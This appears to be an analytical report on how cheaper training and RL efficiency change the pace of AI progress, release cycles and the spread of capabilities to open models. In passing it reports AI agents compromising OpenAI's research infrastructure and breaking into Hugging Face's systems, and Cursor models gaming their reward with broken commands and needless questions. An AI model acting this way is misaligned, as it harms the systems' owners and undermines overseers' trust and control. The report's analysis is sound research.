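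That saving is large, but it comes from comparing two companies as well as two dates. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, part of the difference already existed in 2025, and the industry as a whole improved more slowly than the comparison suggests.

### How much of the growth comes from efficiency

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions add up only as logarithms:

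efficiency's share = ln 6 ÷ ln 24 = 1.79 ÷ 3.18 = 56%

The fourfold figure is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). At that rate, efficiency's share would fall to 53%. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency only 2.7-fold, as in the older estimate, the share is 42%. Either compute or efficiency could therefore be the larger factor, depending on which published estimates are used.

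Now suppose that researchers become so productive that efficiency grows twelvefold a year instead of sixfold. Effective compute grows 48-fold, and the pace of growth rises by:

ln 48 ÷ ln 24 = 3.87 ÷ 3.18 = 1.22

Progress is only about 22% faster, even though each year's savings are twice as large. To double the pace, effective compute would have to grow 576-fold (24²) a year, which requires a 144-fold efficiency gain if compute still grows fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency would have to grow about 2.8 times as fast as before. Cotra (2026) gets 2.5 to 3 times from a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

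A new method that halves the cost of training has a much smaller effect than this, because it doubles effective compute only once. Growth then returns to 24-fold a year unless another saving follows. If the method halves only the cost of RL, the gain is smaller still, because pretraining costs as much as before.

The calculation also assumes that efficiency and compute can substitute for each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. In the usual model, capability is C = A × T, where A stands for algorithms and T for training compute. In an extreme alternative in the paper, better algorithms help only while T is greater than A, meaning there is enough compute to exploit them.

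If A and T are both 100, doubling A doubles capability in the usual model, but in the alternative it has no effect until T also rises. The truth is probably in between. The more the best methods depend on scale, the less meaningful it is to attribute 56% of progress to algorithms, since neither factor would have produced much progress without the other.

### Did the capability index bend?

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 provides a natural test. Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on its capability index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for where the lines met.

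The best fit is two straight lines that meet on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast (90% interval: 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines fit the data clearly better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. They also fit better in 80 to 90% of 2,000 resamplings of the data, depending on the penalty.

The date is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning models caused the speedup, because its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, and OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 12. The fitting method may explain the early date. It requires the lines to meet, so it turns a sudden jump into a steeper slope that begins earlier. The record did jump, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to almost 143 for o1 in December.

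A second analysis by Epoch AI avoids the problem by separating the two kinds of model. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning.

But the scores of non-reasoning models rose unevenly. The best score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These rates are rough because they are calculated from endpoints, and GPT-4's score alone has an interval nine points wide. Even so, something other than long reasoning seems to have sped up in 2024 as well. GPT-4.5's size and newer training examples may both have helped.

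The 2026 scores show no clear second bend in the overall record, because the rate of increase since December 2025 depends on the end date chosen. From December 2024 to December 2025, the record rose by 12.6 points a year. By April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, it had gained another 6.6 points, a rate of 18 points a year. Claude Fable 5 added less than a point in June, and no model had beaten its score of 162.5 by early August. The rate from December to early August was below 12 points a year.

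These figures also show that a change in algorithmic savings would be hard to see in the index. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If efficiency began to grow twelvefold a year instead of sixfold, the index's slope would rise from 14 points a year to 17. Epoch AI's test could barely detect that, because even for the change in 2024, its data only narrowed the size to between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold.

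The same reasoning limits how much algorithmic savings can have contributed to the 2024 speed-up. If efficiency growth had jumped from 2.7-fold to sixfold a year, with compute still growing fourfold, the pace would have risen by 34%, which is close to the bottom of the interval. Longer answers could plausibly explain some of the rest, because they use compute that training budgets do not include.

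### METR's task-length series

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and records how long they take. For each model, its researchers fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

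| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 9 months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and about every 4 months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing only endpoints can exaggerate a change, and estimates of the speed-up that use more models are lower. Epoch AI applied its two-line method to this series and found a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than the date of the bend in Epoch's own index does.

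In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that AI task horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought that a big increase in RL might bring horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its long-run average, without any very large jump.

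*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, gives a larger figure, with growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a large share of compute and laboratories can no longer increase it so quickly. RL's share did become that large, by SemiAnalysis's estimates, but neither the capability index nor METR's series had clearly slowed by the middle of the year.

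By then, METR's original tasks were too easy to answer the question. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How far to trust the task lengths

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people who tried a task and failed. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as METR estimated, the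 time needed to double it stays the same. The trend would change if METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers, but nobody outside METR can check this without more data.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

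This probably strengthens the case for an acceleration. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the best models' horizon grew slowly, even though a small improvement was enough to lengthen it considerably. It grew faster afterwards, when each doubling required more improvement.

The series may not describe useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based projections with data on how AI performs research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. The growth comparison also covers only four months at one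 company.

### Anthropic's later speed-up

Progress in Anthropic's models may have accelerated a second time, starting around October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that Anthropic does not publish. METR's central estimate is roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

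METR attributes most of this to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that the RL speed-up of 2024 reached Anthropic a year late. The redactions make that hard to test from outside too.

Public scores give much weaker evidence. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From then to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it rose at a rate of about 15 points a year. The rate is about 23 if the period instead ends twelve days later with Claude Fable 5, which belongs to the stronger Mythos class. The speed-up is therefore 13% or 70%, depending on whether that one release is included. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models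 rule out a one-time jump, but the scores for those models also come from inside the company.

### From a faster trend to its cause

Compute and methods improve together, so one cannot tell from a faster trend which of them caused it. In 2024 the laboratories introduced long reasoning, spent more on RL and improved their RL methods, all within a few months.

Discovering new methods also takes compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop their recipe, and Cotra treats experiments and researchers as about equally important in finding new savings. Some algorithmic progress therefore comes from compute used earlier, and a laboratory that stopped adding chips would probably find new savings more slowly.

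Benchmarks favour the skills that RL trains because, like verifiable rewards, they mostly depend on results that software can check. METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore added more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The speed-up since 2024 may be real for programming and mathematics but much smaller for work that depends on judgment.

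Algorithmic savings can also contribute to progress without bending the trend. In the earlier example, efficiency grows sixfold and effective compute grows 24-fold every year, so the logarithm of effective compute rises in a straight line. If the savings stopped, effective compute would grow only fourfold a year, and the line would have 44% of its previous slope. More than half of the progress in this example therefore depends on new savings. Cotra notes that each saving takes more work to find than the last, so research effort has to keep growing to keep the line straight.

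Another reason the 2024 bend is weak evidence about cheaper RL is that it came when laboratories began spending far more on RL. Lower costs made that increase more affordable, but no published data separate the effect of lower costs from that of larger budgets.

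## How far cheaper training shortens the time between models

A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to do RL does not have to release its next model sooner. Suppose its RL stage takes 54 days, and a new method does the same work on the same chips in a quarter of the time. The laboratory can finish the stage in 13.5 days and move on. It can also run the chips for all 54 days and do four times as much RL, or do the original amount and use the remaining 40.5 days for trial runs of other training recipes.

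Cheaper training directly shortens the wait for the next model only if the developer uses the savings to finish early. Using them for a larger run produces a better model on the original date. If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points to the model's score, four times as much compute adds about 6 points. Using the savings for trial runs doesn't improve the current model, but it may reveal another way to make training cheaper.

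### How much shorter the cycle gets

Let f be the share of the time between two models that RL takes up, and s the factor by which RL gets faster. If the laboratory uses the whole saving to finish early, the new cycle, as a fraction of the old one, is:

new cycle = (1 − f) + f/s

If RL takes 30% of the cycle (f = 0.3) and becomes four times faster (s = 4), the new cycle is 0.7 + 0.075 = 0.775 times as long as the old one, or 22.5% shorter. A 180-day cycle with 54 days of RL would shrink to about 140 days. Even if RL took no time, the other 126 days of work would remain.

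| Share of the cycle taken by RL (f) | RL twice as fast | RL four times as fast | RL takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% shorter | 7.5% shorter | 10% shorter |
| 0.3 | 15% shorter | 22.5% shorter | 30% shorter |
| 0.6 | 30% shorter | 45% shorter | 60% shorter |

Both f and s are easy to overestimate in this formula. The share f should include only the days when everything else is waiting for RL. If engineers spend 20 of the 54 days preparing the product that the model will run in, and would need those days anyway, f is 34/180, or 0.19. The speed-up s is in elapsed time, and it can be much smaller than the saving in cost. For example, a laboratory that halves its chip-hours by using half as many chips finishes no sooner.

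The leading laboratories do not publish their values of f, but f is probably larger for a developer that starts from an existing pretrained model, because that developer skips the longest of the other stages.

### What developers did with their savings

So far, developers have mostly done more RL. OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures count operations, so they don't include any gains from better training recipes.

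Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did the same on a smaller scale. It launched its coding model Composer 1.5 on February 9, 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). The model used the same pretrained model as Composer 1, but Cursor scaled RL 20 times further, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary of Cursor's announcement. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, says Cursor spent more compute on this later training than the original developer had spent on pretraining. Even if each unit of RL had become four times cheaper in the meantime, Cursor would still have paid five times as much for RL.

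Cursor also released models quickly, following Composer 1.5 with Composer 2 and then Composer 2.5 at an average interval of about seven weeks. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reported that Composer 2.5 was out by May 19. Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor did more training on harder tasks and introduced new learning methods. The intervals were short largely because Moonshot had already done the pretraining, and Cursor has not published how long its own RL runs took.

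The interval between updates can shrink much further than this. Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with customers, and daily.dev reports that it can ship a new version every five hours. Cursor reports that, in a comparison on live users, the retrained Composer 1.5 made edits that stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. A developer can evidently release models several times a day with little change in ability from one to the next.

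Release dates at the largest laboratories do not show a clear effect of cheaper RL. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The gap stayed at about four months, although OpenAI's RL budget grew greatly. Including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.3, which this list omits, would make the gaps shorter and less regular.

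The time between Anthropic's models got shorter. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 six months later, followed by Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), but these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are closer to one generation released in parts than to four generations.

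Companies choose what to call a new model, so the time needed for a fixed gain in capability is more informative than the time between releases. On Epoch AI's index, a 5-point gain took about seven months at the pace before April 2024 and takes about four at the pace since then. Even if a laboratory releases models as often as before, each can therefore improve more on the last. Cheaper RL is only one of several possible causes of the faster pace.

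An incident at OpenAI gives some idea of what happens to chips that suddenly become available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that RL training ran on and, for two weeks, paused RL on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

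In the following week, OpenAI assigned 59.2% fewer chips to RL on Astra-class models and 17.2% more to RL on its other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. The evidence covers one week, and a restriction rather than a better method freed the chips. Still, a laboratory with experiments waiting would probably reassign chips freed by a better method just as quickly.

Regular figures on how laboratories divide their compute would better show how far cheaper training shortens the time between models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing these figures, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

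### What else takes time

Cheaper training does not shorten the time needed to build RL environments, each of which combines a task, the software in which the model acts and a way to grade the result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If one engineer needs two days to build an environment and check it for ways a model could cheat, a team of 50 needs about 120 working days for 3,000 environments.

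Faster training also uses up tasks faster. Khatri and colleagues' recipe used each of its 53,000 mathematics problems once in about 1,100 steps. A developer that uses a fourfold saving to run four times as many steps must repeat the same problems more often or find new ones.

Cursor avoids some of this work by learning from real customers, but its models have also learned to exploit the reward. daily.dev describes a version of Composer that learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score. Another version put off difficult edits by asking the customer unnecessary questions. Engineers had to notice these behaviors and change the reward before more training could help.

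Long tasks also limit s. According to a talk summarized by AI Engineer, one attempt at Cursor may install software and run a long series of commands while another finishes quickly. Cursor spreads the work to keep chips busy, but this does not shorten the longest attempt. Suppose a run has 400 steps, each of which must wait for a three-hour attempt. The run then lasts at least 50 days. If the developer lets the model learn from attempts that are up to eight updates old, eight updates can happen during those three hours, and the minimum falls to about six days. A shorter run would require quicker tasks or even older data.

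Researchers also need chips for the experiments that come before the main run. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of compute had also grown a great deal, so the company can't attribute the increase to better tools alone. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. More efficient RL reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that may be its most important effect on later models.

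Pretraining can also delay a release. Cursor found with Composer 2 that lowering the pretraining loss made later RL more productive. A laboratory with a much better pretrained model due in two months may therefore do better to wait for it than to start a large RL run on the old one.

Low morale and company priorities can also delay new models. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quotes a DeepMind employee who said that Google had not made coding agents a priority because it was busy defending its search business from ChatGPT. Others described burnout and unhappiness about a military contract. We can't tell from these anonymous accounts how many weeks Google lost to these problems, but better training code would not have changed what it chose to work on.

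Security delays can be as long as the time saved by cheaper training. In the 180-day example, making RL four times faster saved about 40 days, and a two-week pause like OpenAI's would cancel about a third of that.

### AI that finds the next saving

The discussion so far treats a saving as a single event. But if a better model helps researchers find the next saving sooner, one improvement could speed up many later cycles. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far this would go. Some expected rapid acceleration, while others saw AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

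The cycle formula applies to this loop as well. Suppose that finding and testing new methods takes 40% of a 180-day cycle, and that each new model makes this work 1.25 times as fast as before. The first improvement shortens the cycle to about 166 days. After five improvements, this work is about three times as fast as at the start, and the cycle takes about 132 days. The cycle can't fall below 108 days unless AI also speeds up the other 60%. If savings get harder to find, as they usually do, the cycle shrinks more slowly.

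The most direct evidence that models can find savings comes from an internal test at Anthropic, which asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models have clearly become much better at this, but a laboratory's real training code has already been heavily tuned, and the code that a model improves may be a small part of the whole. If a component takes a tenth of a run's time, making it 52 times as fast shortens the run by less than 10%.

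#### OpenAI's task figures

OpenAI has published the most detail on what agents do in its research. In mid-August 2026, agents at its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October that had risen to $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

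Agents are also finishing more of the work without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. This matters for RL because similar software generates the rollouts, which takes most of an RL run's time. Agents that watch a run overnight can save the researcher time and catch failures early, but cutting the cost of the run itself often requires the kind of engineering they still usually fail at.

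It is hard to estimate from these success rates how much faster progress becomes. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may pick the ones most likely to succeed. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain results. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because the work that AI cannot do takes up a growing share of people's time.

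Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance dropped during 2026 as agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This use of AI plausibly shortens the wait between experiments, though nobody has published how many days it saves per model.

#### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

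The estimate of roughly twice the earlier pace comes largely from Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

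METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so the speed-up may well have come through better methods. But METR's public report gives no separate figures for pretraining and RL, so we can't tell from it whether cheaper RL contributed much or little.

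Anthropic's redactions include the estimates that might have shown how far cheaper training shortens the time between models. The company removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a believable reason to withhold a list of successful savings, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment where they would most like to check it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned review of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

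Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is hard to compare with OpenAI's warning about compute because the details are redacted. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

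Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

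Other evidence from Anthropic is weaker. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implied each researcher's output had more than doubled, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Staff surveys also have problems. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

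Making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same factor either, because they still need chips for their experiments. Suppose researchers' output and experimental compute matter equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. Doubling researchers' output with the same number of chips then raises the rate by 41%, and doubling the rate would require quadrupling their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic's staff are probably not close to that. A fourfold increase would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work every hour.

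#### Google DeepMind's account

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he credited it with the faster release schedule too.

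AI now helps Google's researchers design new models, produce training data and find faults, according to Faisal. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee this process, and did not claim that it runs by itself.

These remarks don't show how much AI has sped Google up. A laboratory can depend heavily on AI without progressing any faster than before, if the help only offsets the growing effort needed for each new saving. Kavukcuoglu also had an obvious interest in making the new models sound impressive. His account is weaker evidence than OpenAI's task figures or METR's estimate for Anthropic, which are at least based on measurements.

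## How savings put strong models within reach of more developers and below legal thresholds

Cheaper training lets a small developer build a model that only rich developers could build before. It also lets the rich ones build something better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect, and describe both with one formula:

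performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and a better RL recipe improves f_a. Between 2017 and 2021, improvements in f_h and f_a together reduced the cost of training an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 to $5.

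Pilz and colleagues follow a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, as efficiency improves. At first only the laboratory can reach a new capability. The company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the laboratory has moved well beyond it. Dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, would therefore usually appear first at a few rich developers and then spread.

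If everyone has the same methods, the wait is easy to estimate. A follower with a budget r times smaller than the leader's can match the leader's present model once efficiency has grown r-fold. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year:

wait in years = ln r ÷ ln g

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the benchmark-based estimate for language models, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 15 months to match a capability the leader has reached, and one with a thousandth waits almost four years. If efficiency grew twelvefold a year, the waits would fall to about 11 months and less than three years. Faster savings shorten the period in which only a few developers have a capability, even if the leader stays as far ahead.

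Leading developers also raise their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A follower with a fixed budget still reaches GPT-3's level just as soon, but falls further behind OpenAI's newest model.

### Which effect savings in reinforcement learning favour

A saving in RL helps developers who are behind catch up when the leaders' scores are already near the limit for a given model and set of problems, because the leaders then gain little from it. If a small developer and a rich one trained the same model on the same problems, the saving would bring their scores closer together. The leading laboratories avoid this by moving to better pretrained models and harder tasks, where a saving helps them as much as anyone.

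Who can use a saving also depends on who knows about it. DeepSeek published its method, and other groups soon reproduced it. But Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

Suppose two laboratories' effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example, and RL takes half of their training compute. Halving the compute needed for RL cuts the total for a given model by a quarter, which equals about 33 days of growth. A laboratory that finds a way to do this and keeps it secret adds about a month to its lead. If it publishes the method, both laboratories reach their next models about a month sooner and the lead stays the same.

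Developers who follow the leaders also need a good pretrained model to start from, and few can afford to make one. The effect of cheaper RL on access therefore depends heavily on the companies that release open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### A coding model built on an open one

*Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took this route in September 2026. Cognition started from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot had already trained with a great deal of RL for programming, and then did more RL of its own.

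| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Cognition's RL added 4.5 to 5.8 points on each test. On FrontierCode, this closed 87% of the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1, at a cost to users 64% lower than Fable 5.1's. But FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4, where every model scores much lower than on version 2.1, a 5.8-point gain closed only 17% of the gap. SWE-2 is good evidence that a smaller company can match the leaders on familiar programming tasks and still be far behind on harder ones.

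Several of the savings described earlier made the project more manageable. Cognition used 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic to reduce memory, which let it generate rollouts about as fast as for its previous model, although the new one had almost three times as many parameters. It also trained the model to work at several levels of effort in a single run, using the reward:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λ is larger for lower effort levels. With λ at 0.1 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.8 and one that costs $5 earns 0.5. Moonshot had trained a separate specialist for each pairing of subject and effort level, then combined them into one model.

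More efficient RL did not remove the other expenses. Cognition tripled its number of RL environments for SWE-2 and repeatedly tightened the software that checks the model's work. Just storing a model the size of Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter takes 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 H100 chips, and training needs much more memory.

### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he took its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

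The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Lags at release show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capability index, but gives three months on another page. These averages are too close, and depend too much on which models are included, to show that the lag has changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's task-length data. Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

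Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is probably a poor forecast, because some open developers train their models to imitate closed ones, which helps less as the gap closes, and Mozilla itself describes a gap that "resets every release cycle".

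These lags mostly apply to well-funded developers trailing the leader. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a model three or four months behind was trained with between a third and a half of the leader's effective compute. A university group with a thousandth of the budget could not train such a model but can download one. By releasing their models' parameters, a few companies have therefore widened access more than the falling cost of training alone could have in the same time.

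The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in time stays the same. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. At those rates, a model four months behind the frontier would trail it by about 3 points before April 2024 and about 5 points after.

### Why complete training is getting harder to afford

Lambert compares post-training in November 2026 with pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach of most researchers. One reason post-training is moving out of reach is the length of the tasks. In a day of production RL at Microsoft AI, the median attempt took 7 minutes and a single turn for mathematics or science problems, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering tasks. Longer attempts use more memory, and many need another language model to grade them.

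Safety measures add to computing costs. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

Training recipes have also become more elaborate. DeepSeek made R1 with a short sequence of training stages. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, a developer trains a separate specialist model for each subject, often with its own RL, and then trains one final model to learn from all of them. A developer that wants ten specialists has to pay for ten training projects before starting on the model it will release.

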